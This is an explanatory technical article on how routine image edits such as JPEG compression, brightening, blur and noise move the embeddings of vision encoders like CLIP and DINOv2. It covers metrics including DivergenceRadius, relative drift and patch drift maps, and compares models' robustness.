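# How Common Image Edits Change the Embeddings of Vision Foundation Models

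## Image embeddings and everyday image edits

An image embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred to a couple of thousand long, that a neural network called an encoder computes from a picture. Pictures with similar content should get similar lists, so software can sort, search and match pictures by comparing the numbers. A vision foundation model is an encoder trained on a very large collection of images. Other people then reuse it for many tasks, often unchanged.

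Most pictures are altered before they reach an encoder. Phones compress them, messaging apps shrink them, and people brighten them. These edits leave the picture looking the same but change its pixels, and usually its embedding too. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of edit and concluded that the models are generally not robust to them.

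### From pixels to a vector

Most encoders need every image in one standard form. A copy of OpenAI's code on the model-sharing site Hugging Face shows the usual steps. The code resizes the image so that its shorter side has the required number of pixels, often 224, computing each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby old ones. It then keeps only the central square, which removes a quarter of the area of a photo in the common 4:3 shape. Finally, it normalises the colours by scaling each value from the 0–255 range to 0–1, subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. For red, the mean is about 0.481 and the standard deviation about 0.269.

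Normalising uses the same constants for every image, so it does not cancel a change in brightness. Adding 20 to a pixel's red value raises the corresponding encoder input by about 0.29 in any image. The constants also need to match the model, because the wrong ones significantly degrade performance, according to *Image preprocessing*, a guide to the open-source CLIP software OpenCLIP.

The model then cuts the image into patches. In the base-size model that Hugging Face's *DINOv2* documents, each patch is 14 pixels on a side, so a 224-pixel square yields 16 × 16 = 256 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch's 588 numbers (14 × 14 pixels in three colours) into a vector of 768. The model adds information about the patch's position and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. All 257 vectors then pass through 12 transformer layers. In each layer, every vector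 takes in a weighted mix of the others, with weights that the layer computes from the vectors. By the end, each vector depends on the whole image, so an edit to one corner can alter all of them.

The output is again 257 vectors of 768 numbers. The 256 patch vectors describe places in the image, and programs use them for tasks such as estimating depth or outlining objects. Most models of this type use the class token to represent the whole image. Another option is to combine the patch vectors into one. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), a comparison of 24 encoders, averages them for one model family, and *Clipstral* (2026) describes an encoder that takes the largest value at each vector position across all the patches. From here on, "embedding" on its own means the whole-image vector.

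To compare two embeddings *a* and *b*, software usually computes their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 means they are at a right angle, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. A value of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees. Liu and colleagues note that many models scale each embedding to length 1, so that all embeddings lie on a sphere. The denominator in the formula is then 1, and the cosine similarity is simply the sum of products.

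### CLIP, DINOv2 and their successors

What an embedding captures depends on what the training rewarded. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million images and the texts that accompanied them on the internet. One network embeds the image and another embeds the text. Training takes a batch of 32,768 pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. It then raises the similarity of the true pairs and lowers that of the false ones, of which each batch holds more than a billion. For image *i*, with embedding $v_i$ and matching text $t_i$, the quantity to minimise is

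$$-\log\frac{e^{\gamma\, v_i\cdot t_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma\, v_i\cdot t_j}}$$

where γ is a scale that the model also learns. The full loss averages this with the same expression for texts. No term in it compares one image with another, and the only alteration that the training made to the images was a random square crop.

Meta's DINOv2 trains without text. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, argue that captions only approximate what an image contains, so training on them limits what the encoder retains, especially at the pixel level. In their method, two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of one image. Each copy converts its class token into a set of probabilities, $p_s$ for the student and $p_t$ for the teacher, and training minimises $-\sum p_t \log p_s$, which pulls the student's output towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a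 running average of the student's past weights. For a second loss, the researchers mask some of the student's patches and train it to match the teacher's output at those positions. A third term spreads out the embeddings in each batch. The team selected the 142 million training images from a much larger pool of web pictures by their similarity to curated collections.

DINOv2 is a self-supervised encoder, which learns from images alone, while CLIP is a vision-language encoder. Choi, Lee and Lee (2025) explain in *Training-free Detection of AI-generated images via Cropping Robustness* that self-supervised training standardly uses random cropping followed by resizing so that different parts of a picture, at different scales, give consistent embeddings.

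Both have successors. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, February 2025) presented Google DeepMind's vision-language family, which is trained with captioning and self-supervised losses in addition to matching images with texts. Meta followed in August 2025 with *DINOv3*, in which Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters, compressed it into smaller ones, and added a technique that stops the patch vectors from degrading during long training. The DINOv3 training set held 1.689 billion pictures from public Instagram posts, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a test of encoders on ultrasound images. The French company Mistral released the newest of the group, Clipstral, on 30 November 2026. It embeds images, videos and text in many languages.

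The families now overlap. SigLIP 2 combines both kinds of training, and *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (2026) describes an encoder that learned in part by imitating SigLIP 2 and DINOv3. Research on edits lags behind these releases. Liu and colleagues measured six models, four versions of CLIP and two of DINOv2. Two of the CLIP versions are ResNets, an older design that slides small learned filters across the image instead of cutting it into patches.

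### What people do with embeddings

In zero-shot classification, a vision-language encoder embeds the image and a short text for each possible class, then predicts the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. This requires no labelled examples of the classes. Radford and colleagues used this method to match the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, without using any of the 1.28 million images that ResNet-50 was trained on.

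When developers have labelled examples, they often keep the encoder fixed and train a linear classifier on its embeddings. This classifier is a single layer that computes one weighted sum of the embedding's numbers for each class.

Nearest-neighbour search ranks stored images by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. The DINOv2 team built part of its training set this way, typically retrieving the four nearest web images for each curated image.

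Copy detection means deciding whether an image is an edited copy of a known image rather than another picture of the same thing. Two tourists' photographs of the Eiffel Tower belong to the same class but are not copies of each other, while a cropped and recompressed version of either photograph is a copy. An embedding for copy detection must change little when an image is edited, but still separate different pictures that a classifier would put in the same class.

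### What each edit does to the pixels

JPEG compression is the most common edit and the least obvious one. The software first separates brightness from colour and often halves the resolution of the colour. It then divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the 64 values of a block as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern, from a flat one (the block's average) to a fine checkerboard. The transform itself loses nothing. The loss comes from rounding each coefficient *F* to a multiple of a step size *q*:

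$$\hat F = q\cdot \mathrm{round}(F/q)$$

The steps are larger for finer patterns because people notice errors there less. In a widely used table for brightness, the step at quality factor 50 is 16 for the flat pattern and 99 for the finest. A coefficient of 40 for the finest pattern therefore becomes 0, and that detail is lost. At quality factor 90, the step for the same pattern is 20, so the coefficient stays 40. At very low quality factors, most coefficients in a block become 0, which leaves smooth squares with visible seams.

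Brightening adds the same amount to every pixel or multiplies every pixel by the same factor. Changing the contrast moves each pixel value towards or away from the image's mean. Both edits leave edges in place, but they clip values that would fall below 0 or rise above 255, and the detail lost in those areas can't be recovered. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which removes fine detail. Noise adds an independent random amount to each pixel, which creates fine detail that was never in the scene. Resizing computes a new grid of pixels from the old one, and shrinking an image discards detail that enlarging it cannot restore.

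Liu and colleagues tested more than ordinary image edits. Besides JPEG compression, brightness, contrast, defocus blur and Gaussian noise, their list includes fog, frost, frosted glass and an elastic distortion of small regions. The last four imitate bad weather or bad optics more than a photo app's default edits.

How much of an edit reaches the transformer depends on how much the encoder shrinks the image. Shrinking the shorter side of a 12-megapixel photo (4,032 by 3,024 pixels) to 224 pixels reduces it 13.5 times, so each pixel of the encoder's input averages an area wider than an 8-by-8 JPEG block. This averaging would remove most of the detail that JPEG discards within a block anyway. Mainly the block's average remains, and JPEG preserves it well. JPEG stores the average as a coefficient eight times as large, so rounding that coefficient to a multiple of 16 changes the average brightness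 by at most one level out of 255. The resizing also reduces independent noise by a factor of roughly 13, but it leaves a change in brightness intact.

For a picture of 500 by 375 pixels the reduction is only about 1.7 times, and much of JPEG's damage survives. If the image is already 224 pixels wide and high, the resizing removes nothing. The same quality factor should thus disturb the embedding of a thumbnail far more than that of a camera original, and a figure for the effect of JPEG means little without the size of the images. (The arithmetic assumes software that averages over all the old pixels when it shrinks an image; some routines sample only a few.)

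Resizing alters fine detail as well as removing it. Choi and colleagues found that cropping and resizing substantially changed the differences between neighbouring pixels, even when the crop was nearly as large as the original. Not all encoders require images to be shrunk to 224 pixels. *Clipstral* describes one that can process images at their native resolution, so more of the changes JPEG compression makes to a large photo should reach it.

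### Common edits and adversarial perturbations

A common edit is a routine operation that somebody applies without any model in mind. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker computes for one particular image, usually with one particular model as the target, so as to do the most harm. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the difference in mathematical form. For a classifier *f*, an image *x* and its correct label *y*, robustness to common corruptions *c* is an average over the corruptions that occur in practice:

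$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[P(f(c(x))=y)\big]$$

Adversarial robustness is the minimum over every change δ smaller than some budget *b*:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|<b} P(f(x+\delta)=y)$$

A model's average robustness to image changes can be high even when its worst-case robustness is close to zero. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier proofs that a network can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to adversarial attack. Robustness to JPEG compression and brightening therefore does not show that a model can resist deliberate attempts to fool it.

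Early work on common edits measured how often classifiers made mistakes. For the benchmark ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 corruptions at five levels of severity to ImageNet's validation images. For each corruption, they added up a network's error rates over the five levels and divided by the total for AlexNet, a network from 2012. ResNet-50 averaged 76.7% of AlexNet's error, but it also made far fewer mistakes on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%). After they subtracted the clean error, the improvement from AlexNet to the ResNets was negligible. These error rates can miss large changes in an embedding, because the predicted label changes only when an edit pushes an image across the boundary between two classes. Search engines and copy detectors compare embeddings directly, so the same changes affect their similarity scores even when the label stays the same.

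## Measuring how far an embedding moves

The simplest measurement is the cosine similarity between an image's embeddings before and after one edit. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026), which tests encoders for chest X-rays, compares clean and corrupted images this way, one severity level at a time. But each result applies to only one setting. JPEG alone has a hundred quality factors, for example, and an embedding that hardly moves at quality 70 may move a lot at quality 30. Liu and colleagues therefore define robustness over a whole range of settings.

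### One value for a range of settings

They write an edit as a function *P*(*x*, *k*), where *x* is the image and *k* is the setting, such as the quality factor in JPEG compression. *K* is the set of settings they study, for example all quality factors from 30 to 70. *K* also includes a setting that leaves the image unchanged, so the original counts as one of the versions.

The encoder *f* turns each version into an embedding of length 1, $v_k = f(P(x,k))$. A robustness value measures how far apart all these embeddings lie. It is 0 when they coincide, and a higher value means a less robust model. The calculation needs no labels. Each image gets one value, and the researchers average these values over a dataset.

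Liu and colleagues compare three such values. One uses the smallest cosine similarity between any two versions, and another uses the largest distance between any two:

$$R_{\cos}=\frac{1-\min_{k,l\in K}\cos(v_k,v_l)}{2}\qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{euc}}=\frac{\max_{k,l\in K}\|v_k-v_l\|}{2}$$

The researchers' own proposal, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all versions. The centre *c* of the ball can be any point:

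$$R_{\mathrm{rad}}=\min_{c}\,\max_{k\in K}\|v_k-c\|$$

The paper calls $R_{\cos}$ "cosine similarity", although it rises as the embeddings become less similar. "Cosine value" and "Euclidean value" are less confusing names for the first two measures.

All three account for distances between edited versions as well as distances from the original. For example, if brightening moves an embedding one way and darkening moves it the opposite way, the two edited versions are about twice as far from each other as either is from the original.

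### Five properties

Liu and colleagues require five things of a robustness value:

1. Bounded domain: it always lies between 0 and 1.
2. Monotonicity: adding settings to *K* never lowers it.
3. Best robustness: it is 0 if every version has the same embedding as the original.
4. Worst robustness: it is 1 if the embeddings of some group of versions add up to the zero vector, which happens when they point evenly in all directions.
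5. Rotational invariance: it stays the same if one rotation turns all the embeddings together.

Most of these properties are easy to check. For instance, adding elements to a set cannot lower its maximum, and a rotation changes neither distances nor angles. The three candidates differ only in worst robustness, which only DivergenceRadius has.

The cosine and Euclidean values fail together because one is the square root of the other. For two vectors of length 1,

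$$\|v_k-v_l\|^2=\|v_k\|^2+\|v_l\|^2-2\,v_k\cdot v_l=2-2\cos(v_k,v_l).$$

The pair with the smallest cosine is therefore also the pair with the largest distance, and halving that distance gives

$$R_{\mathrm{euc}}=\frac{\sqrt{2-2\min\cos}}{2}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\min\cos}{2}}=\sqrt{R_{\cos}}.$$

The two always put individual images in the same order. (Averages over a dataset could in principle disagree, since the average of square roots is not the square root of the average.)

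Three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, illustrate the failure. They add up to zero, so a value with the worst-robustness property must equal 1. But each pair has a cosine of −0.5, which gives a cosine value of 0.75 and a Euclidean value of 0.866. Rescaling doesn't help because, as Liu and colleagues point out, any increasing function that maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1 still maps 0.75 to a value below 1.

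DivergenceRadius gives exactly 1 here, and the proof works for any number of vectors. Suppose that $v_1,\dots,v_n$ add up to zero and that a ball with centre *c* and radius *r* contains them all. Then for each one

$$\|v_i-c\|^2=1-2\,v_i\cdot c+\|c\|^2\le r^2.$$

Adding these *n* inequalities gives $n+n\|c\|^2\le nr^2$, because the middle terms add up to $-2\,c\cdot\sum v_i$, which is zero. Therefore $r^2\ge 1+\|c\|^2\ge 1$. The radius is also at most 1, because the ball of radius 1 around the origin contains every embedding.

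### What the smallest ball adds

Routine edits rarely scatter an embedding in all directions. Suppose instead that three versions of an image have embeddings at 0, 8 and 12 degrees along one arc. The two outer ones are 2 sin 6° = 0.209 apart, so the Euclidean value is 0.105. A ball of that radius centred halfway between them also contains the embedding at 8 degrees, which is only 0.035 from the centre, so DivergenceRadius is 0.105 as well. The two values agree whenever the ball drawn around the farthest pair contains all the other embeddings.

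Jung's theorem, a classical result in geometry, limits how much they can differ in other cases. If no two points of a set in *d* dimensions are more than *D* apart, a ball of radius $D\sqrt{d/(2(d+1))}$ can hold the whole set. No ball of radius less than *D*/2 can hold two points that are *D* apart. Since *D* is twice the Euclidean value,

$$R_{\mathrm{euc}}\;\le\; R_{\mathrm{rad}}\;\le\; R_{\mathrm{euc}}\sqrt{\frac{2d}{d+1}}\;<\;\sqrt2\,R_{\mathrm{euc}}.$$

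The limit is tighter for small sets, because *n* points always fit in a flat space of *n* − 1 dimensions. With three versions, the ratio is at most 1.155, which the 120-degree example reaches. With six points (an original and five edited versions), DivergenceRadius can exceed the Euclidean value by at most 29%.

In practice, DivergenceRadius adds little to the smallest cosine, which is simpler to compute and easier to picture. Liu and colleagues write that the worst-robustness case does not occur with the edits they tested, and their smallest cosine tracks losses of accuracy about as closely as DivergenceRadius does.

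The ball's centre is useful because the line to it from the origin gives the direction that minimises the largest angle to any version. DivergenceRadius is the sine of that angle, so a value of 0.084 means that all versions lie within 4.8 degrees of this direction.

### From a radius to a cosine

The same limits turn a radius into a range for the smallest cosine. If DivergenceRadius is *r*, the largest distance *D* lies between √2·*r* and 2*r*. The cosine at distance *D* is 1 − *D*²/2, so

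$$1-2r^2\;\le\;\min\cos\;\le\;1-r^2.$$

For CLIP ViT-L/14, a large vision-transformer version of CLIP, Liu and colleagues report an average of 0.084 under JPEG compression, which corresponds to a smallest cosine of about 0.986 to 0.993. The two most different versions are thus 7 to 10 degrees apart. Papers that report drift as a plain distance would put the same movement at 0.12 to 0.17, since DivergenceRadius is a radius and not a diameter. (The conversion is exact for one image only. When images vary a lot, the average of *r*² is well above the square of the average *r*, and the average cosine is lower than the formula suggests.)

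The paper's charts of the cosine value don't fit this conversion. A radius of 0.084 implies a cosine value between 0.0035 and 0.0071, and a radius of 0.146, the average for a DINOv2 model under defocus blur, implies at most about 0.02. Yet the cosine charts have the same axes as the DivergenceRadius charts, up to 0.18, 0.20 or 0.24 depending on the dataset. The shared axes could be a layout choice, but a scatter plot of accuracy against the cosine value has an axis marked from 0.04 to 0.16, and a cosine value of 0.04 would require a DivergenceRadius of at least 0.2. One panel in the set of cosine charts is also labelled "DivergenceRadius".

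The charts may show the Euclidean value under the wrong name, but the paper gives no explanation. The difference is large. A cosine value of 0.1 means a smallest cosine of 0.8, or an angle of 37 degrees, while a DivergenceRadius of 0.1 allows at most 11.5 degrees. The order of the models may well be right in both sets of charts, but only the stated radii can safely be converted into angles.

### Computing the value from a few settings

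To find the smallest ball, Liu and colleagues use an algorithm that Emo Welzl published in 1991. It adds the points one at a time in random order and keeps the smallest ball that contains the points added so far. If the next point lies inside the ball, the ball stays the same. If it lies outside, it must lie on the surface of the new smallest ball, so the algorithm finds the smallest ball that contains the earlier points and has the new point on its surface.

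The paper gives the running time as O(*dn*) for *n* embeddings of *d* numbers each. For a fixed *d*, Welzl's method does take time proportional to *n*, but O(*dn*) is optimistic in general because the constant grows very fast with *d*. This growth hardly matters for six embeddings, because they fit in five dimensions whatever *d* is.

Some edit parameters, such as noise strength, can take infinitely many values, so the researchers compute DivergenceRadius from a sample of them. They compared evenly spaced values with random ones, using CLIP ViT-L/14, JPEG compression and ImageNet photographs. DivergenceRadius was almost constant with five or more evenly spaced values, while random sampling needed at least 20.

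This is probably because evenly spaced settings always include both ends of the range, and the strongest edit usually moves the embedding farthest. For JPEG, the five evenly spaced quality settings are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. The lowest quality averages 36.7 among five random draws from the same range and 31.9 among 20. Because a sample covers only some of the possible settings, it can underestimate the true maximum movement but never overestimate it.

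The comparison covered only JPEG, and five settings may be too few for other edits. The damage from JPEG grows fairly steadily as quality falls, but if an edit does the most harm somewhere in the middle of its range, its most harmful setting could fall between the sampled values.

An edit with a random component, such as Gaussian noise, produces a different image on each draw, even at the same strength. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) therefore averages DINOv2's cosine similarity over three draws at each noise level. In the framework of Liu and colleagues, the random draw could be included in the setting *k*. The worst-case value would then tend to rise with more draws, so results would be comparable only if they used the same number of draws.

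### The choice of range, and worst case against average

A robustness value depends on *K* as much as on the formula. Liu and colleagues used these ranges:

| Edit | Setting | Range |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Quality factor | 30 to 70 |
| Brightness | Change in the "value" channel of the colour | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Contrast | Factor applied to deviations from the mean | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Defocus blur | Blurring disk | 1 to 5 |
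| Elastic distortion | Scaling factor | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Fog | Density | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Frost | Weight of the frost | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Frosted glass | Standard deviation | 0.2 to 1.0 |

Leaving out JPEG qualities above 70 probably makes little difference, because the worst-case value depends mostly on the strongest compression. Leaving out darkening and contrast increases (all the contrast factors are below 1) could matter more. A wider range of settings could only raise the worst-case value.

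JPEG quality and blur settings also have no common scale, so a quality of 30 can't be equated with a blur setting of 5. A finding that blur moves embeddings more than JPEG compression therefore depends partly on the range of settings tested for each. Comparing models under the same edit and range avoids this problem.

The result also depends on whether one reports the average or the worst case. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) edited images for models that answer questions about pictures. Shifting the image changed 6.2% of all answers, but for 16.8% of images at least one of the shifts changed the answer. Across all edits, the figures were 7.9% and 37.6%. The second figure is higher because it counts an image if any of its edited versions changes the answer. For rescaling, both figures were 7.9%, as they would be if each image had only one rescaled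 version.

An average avoids that effect but requires an assumption about how often each setting occurs. *DRIFT* (2026), which presents a detector of AI-generated images, averages the drift over randomly sampled edits. An average suits a search engine that receives a known mix of uploads, but the worst case is more informative when a single missed match would be a serious problem. Even so, the worst case over five JPEG qualities is a mild test, because it doesn't involve a search for the pixel changes that move the embedding farthest.

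### Why the same distance means different things in different models

Comparing these values across models assumes that a distance of 0.1 means the same in each model. That would be reasonable if every model spread its embeddings evenly over the sphere. Two unrelated embeddings would then have a cosine similarity close to 0, typically between about -0.04 and 0.04 for 512-dimensional embeddings.

In practice, image embeddings occupy a narrow cone. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) computed the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair among 5,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of captioned pictures. The average was 0.47 for a CLIP vision transformer and 0.56 for a small ResNet trained on ImageNet. Even the least similar pairs had positive cosines, 0.05 and 0.23 respectively.

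The cone appears even without training. A ResNet with random weights gave an average cosine of 0.99. Liang and colleagues prove that a wide layer of random weights, followed by a step that sets negative numbers to zero, very probably increases the cosine between two inputs unless they are already close. Each further layer narrows the cone.

How narrow it is depends on the model and the pictures. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports an average cosine of about 0.3 for CLIP, also on COCO. With pictures of single letters and digits, *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) found an average of 0.713 for a CLIP model and 0.877 for a DINO model, the self-supervised predecessor of DINOv2. In that DINO model, a cosine of 0.88 between an image and its edited version would be about the same as the average between two different characters.

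The kind of training does not reliably predict the cosines between a model's embeddings of different images. Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, plotted these cosines for ImageNet photographs and found almost identical distributions for SigLIP and SigLIP 2, although only SigLIP 2 was trained with a self-supervised loss.

The clearest demonstration that one cosine threshold does not suit every encoder comes from text. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) gave six text encoders the same 1,379 sentence pairs. People had rated 24.5% of the pairs as very similar, but a cosine threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% with one encoder and 84.5% with another. All six encoders still put the pairs in nearly the right order, so they differed far more in scale than in ranking. To correct for this, Tacheny fits an increasing function for each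 encoder that converts cosines into human ratings.

Comparisons of image encoders often omit such a correction. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) rotates images and compares the raw cosines of several encoders. DINOv2's similarity falls most steeply, while SigLIP's stays relatively high. DINOv2 may be more sensitive to rotation, or it may just spread all images farther apart, and raw cosines cannot distinguish between these explanations.

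### Relative drift

Dividing by the spread removes much of the problem. Relative drift is the distance between an image and its edited version, divided by the typical distance between different images in the same model. For embeddings of length 1 it is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\cos_{\text{edited}}}{1-\cos_{\text{different}}}}$$

where the numerator uses the cosine between the original and the edited version, and the denominator uses a typical cosine between different images. A relative drift of 0 means no movement, and 1 means that the edit moved the embedding as far as replacing the picture would.

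Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between original and edited version | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Drift | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Typical cosine between different images | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Typical distance between different images | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Relative drift | 0.45 | 0.24 |

The edit moves an embedding almost half the distance to another picture's embedding in model A, compared with a quarter in model B. Model A's fraction is larger because its embeddings are so close together, even though it looks steadier by cosine and drift.

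*Transformation Behavior of Images in Latent Space* (Zöllner, Motiwala et al., 2026) applied this method to seven encoders on images of colon tissue. The study divided each drift by the average distance to a random image because raw distances have no unit and each model has its own scale. For every encoder and edit, the average drift was smaller than the average distance between random images. Colour changes moved the embeddings more than flips and crops did.

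Liu and colleagues did not make this correction, so some of their comparisons between model families are uncertain. Under defocus blur, for example, DivergenceRadius averages 0.146 for DINOv2 and 0.108 for the CLIP model of the same size. The correction would reverse this order if different images were more than 1.35 times as far apart in DINOv2 as in CLIP. If CLIP's average cosine is 0.47, DINOv2's would have to be below about 0.03. This is possible, since one of DINOv2's training losses is designed to spread embeddings out. Comparisons of edits within one model do not need the correction.

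Relative drift also has a weakness, because it depends on which "different images" are chosen. Random web photographs are far apart, while pictures of one breed of dog are close together, so the same edit gives a larger relative drift against the dogs. The average distance can also mislead. Zöllner and colleagues found that the variance of the distances between random images was of the same magnitude as their mean, so some unrelated pairs may be much closer than average. For search, the distance to the nearest different image is a stricter measure, because the nearest images cause the errors.

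Wani and colleagues account for the variation by subtracting the average distance to randomly chosen images from the average distance that edits cause, then dividing by the standard deviation. A large negative result means that edits move the embedding much less than switching to a different image would. In their smallest model, pasting text over an image moved the embedding almost as far as switching images, often without changing the model's answer. However, they measured vectors inside a complete question-answering model, where the pasted words can act as an instruction.

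Another approach subtracts the average embedding of a collection from every embedding and rescales the results to length 1. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, this reduced CLIP's average cosine to zero. The approach has nearly the same effect as relative drift, because subtracting the same vector from every embedding leaves the distances between them unchanged, and rescaling enlarges those distances by about $1/\sqrt{1-m}$, where *m* is the average cosine beforehand. If *m* is 0.47, the factor is 1.37.

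Some measures compare the geometry of a whole collection of embeddings, which can stay the same even when every embedding moves. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of encoders for satellite images, uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the arrangement of all embeddings before and after an edit. CKA ignores rotations and changes of scale, so if an edit rotated every embedding by the same 30 degrees, CKA would still show perfect agreement. A search engine could then return the wrong images, because the edited queries would have moved while the stored originals had not. The rotational invariance that Liu and colleagues describe doesn't cause this problem, because the rotation applies to the original and edited versions together. *Beyond Accuracy* therefore also records how far each image's embedding drifts.

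These distances do not measure direction, and a large move can be harmless if it does not bring the embedding closer to a wrong answer. In *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (2026), JPEG compression moved embeddings substantially but reduced the stability of decisions comparatively little.

### Drift maps of the patches

A whole-image embedding cannot show where in the picture a change happened. The patch vectors can. For each position *j* in the grid of patches, let $z_j$ be the vector for the original and $z'_j$ the vector for the edited version. The drift at that position is

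$$d_j=1-\cos(z_j,z'_j),$$

and plotting $d_j$ over the grid gives a map. *DRIFT* uses the length of the difference $z_j-z'_j$ instead of the cosine.

To get one number, *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) averages $d_j$ over all positions for DINOv2 and DINOv3. It leaves out the class token and, for DINOv3, four extra "register" vectors that don't correspond to any position in the image. Averaging $d_j$ captures movements that would cancel out if the patch vectors were averaged first. For example, if an edit moves half the patch vectors one way and the other half equally far the opposite way, their average stays the same, and the drift computed from it would be zero.

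An average over patches can also hide a small local change. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (Hill, 2026) used both the mean and the 99th percentile of the patch distances. Hill resized images to 518 by 518 pixels, which DINOv2 divides into a 37 by 37 grid of 1,369 patches, so only about 14 patches exceed the 99th percentile. A small logo in one corner would barely affect the mean but could raise the 99th percentile sharply.

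Patch maps fail when an edit moves the content. Hill used the 99th percentile of the patch map to tell adversarially altered images from harmlessly edited ones. It separated the two perfectly when the harmless edits were light JPEG compression and slight resizing. When he added stronger harmless edits, including a centre crop, it ranked an altered image above a harmless one only 75% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. On the same test, the distance between class tokens ranked them correctly 98.9% of the time.

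The map fails for crops because cropping and resizing move the content. When the central 90% of the width and height of a 518-pixel square image is enlarged to the original size, content near the edge moves outwards by about 26 pixels, nearly two patches, while content at the centre stays in place. Near the edges, the map therefore compares different parts of the scene. JPEG compression and changes to brightness or contrast don't move content, so the comparison is valid for those edits. Even then, a map shows only roughly where an edit was made, because the transformer's layers mix information from all patches.

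Wani and colleagues add a measure of how smoothly the vectors vary across the grid. They sum the squared distances between neighbouring patch vectors and compare the totals before and after an edit:

$$\Delta E=\sum_{i\sim j}\|z'_i-z'_j\|^2-\sum_{i\sim j}\|z_i-z_j\|^2,$$

where *i* ~ *j* runs over neighbouring positions. A positive result means that neighbouring patches have become less alike, and a negative one that the edit has smoothed out their differences. If an edit added the same vector to every patch, Δ*E* would be zero however far the patches had moved.

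## Which models and which edits show the most drift

Liu and colleagues computed DivergenceRadius for six encoders on the test images of three datasets: ImageNet (50,000 photographs), Food101 (25,250 pictures of dishes) and NYU-Depth V2 (654 indoor scenes). The encoders differ in training, architecture and size:

| Encoder | Architecture | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 86 |
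| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Transformer | 304 |
| CLIP RN50 | ResNet | 38 |
| CLIP RN50×64 | ResNet | 420 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | Transformer | 304 |
| DINOv2 ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 1,136 |

In the transformers' names, B, L and g stand for base, large and giant, and the last number is the width of a patch in pixels.

### CLIP and DINOv2 at the same size

The two L/14 models have the same architecture and size, so their differences come mostly from how OpenAI trained CLIP and Meta trained DINOv2. On ImageNet, JPEG compression gave an average DivergenceRadius of 0.038 for DINOv2 and 0.084 for CLIP. DINOv2's embeddings also moved less under changes in brightness and contrast, fog, Gaussian noise and frosted glass. CLIP's moved less under elastic distortion, frost and defocus blur, which gave 0.108 for CLIP and 0.146 for DINOv2. Liu and colleagues conclude that neither kind of training has a consistent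 advantage.

That conclusion gives equal weight to all nine kinds of edit, including fog, frost, frosted glass and elastic distortion, which people don't normally apply to images. Among the other five, DINOv2's embeddings moved less under all but blur. Blur also caused the most drift of the nine on ImageNet, for both CLIP ViT-L/14 and the giant DINOv2.

The tests left out darkening and increases in contrast, so the embeddings of an encoder that did well in them could still shift a lot under those edits. The strongest brightening was severe, though. It added 0.5 to a value channel that runs from 0 to 1, which raised every pixel with a value above 0.5 to the maximum.

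### Architecture and size

The transformers' embeddings moved less than those of ResNets of similar size under every edit on every dataset. This is the most consistent result in the study, but it comes from two pairs of models, and the models in each pair differ in more than architecture. RN50 has less than half as many parameters as ViT-B/16. RN50×64 takes images 448 pixels wide, twice the usual width, so resizing removes less of the edit's effect before the image reaches the network.

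Tests of classification accuracy support the result only in part, because the effect of architecture depends on the edit. *Do Vision-Language Foundational models show Robust Visual Perception?* (2024) found that a ResNet version of CLIP deteriorated considerably more than the transformers under snow, fog, motion blur and noise. But *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that the convolutional versions of CLIP (the family that includes ResNets) held up better than the transformers under corruptions that take account of a scene's depth, such as fog and the blur from a moving camera, and that their advantage grew with severity. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier test of 84 CLIP models in which architecture strongly affected sensitivity to blur.

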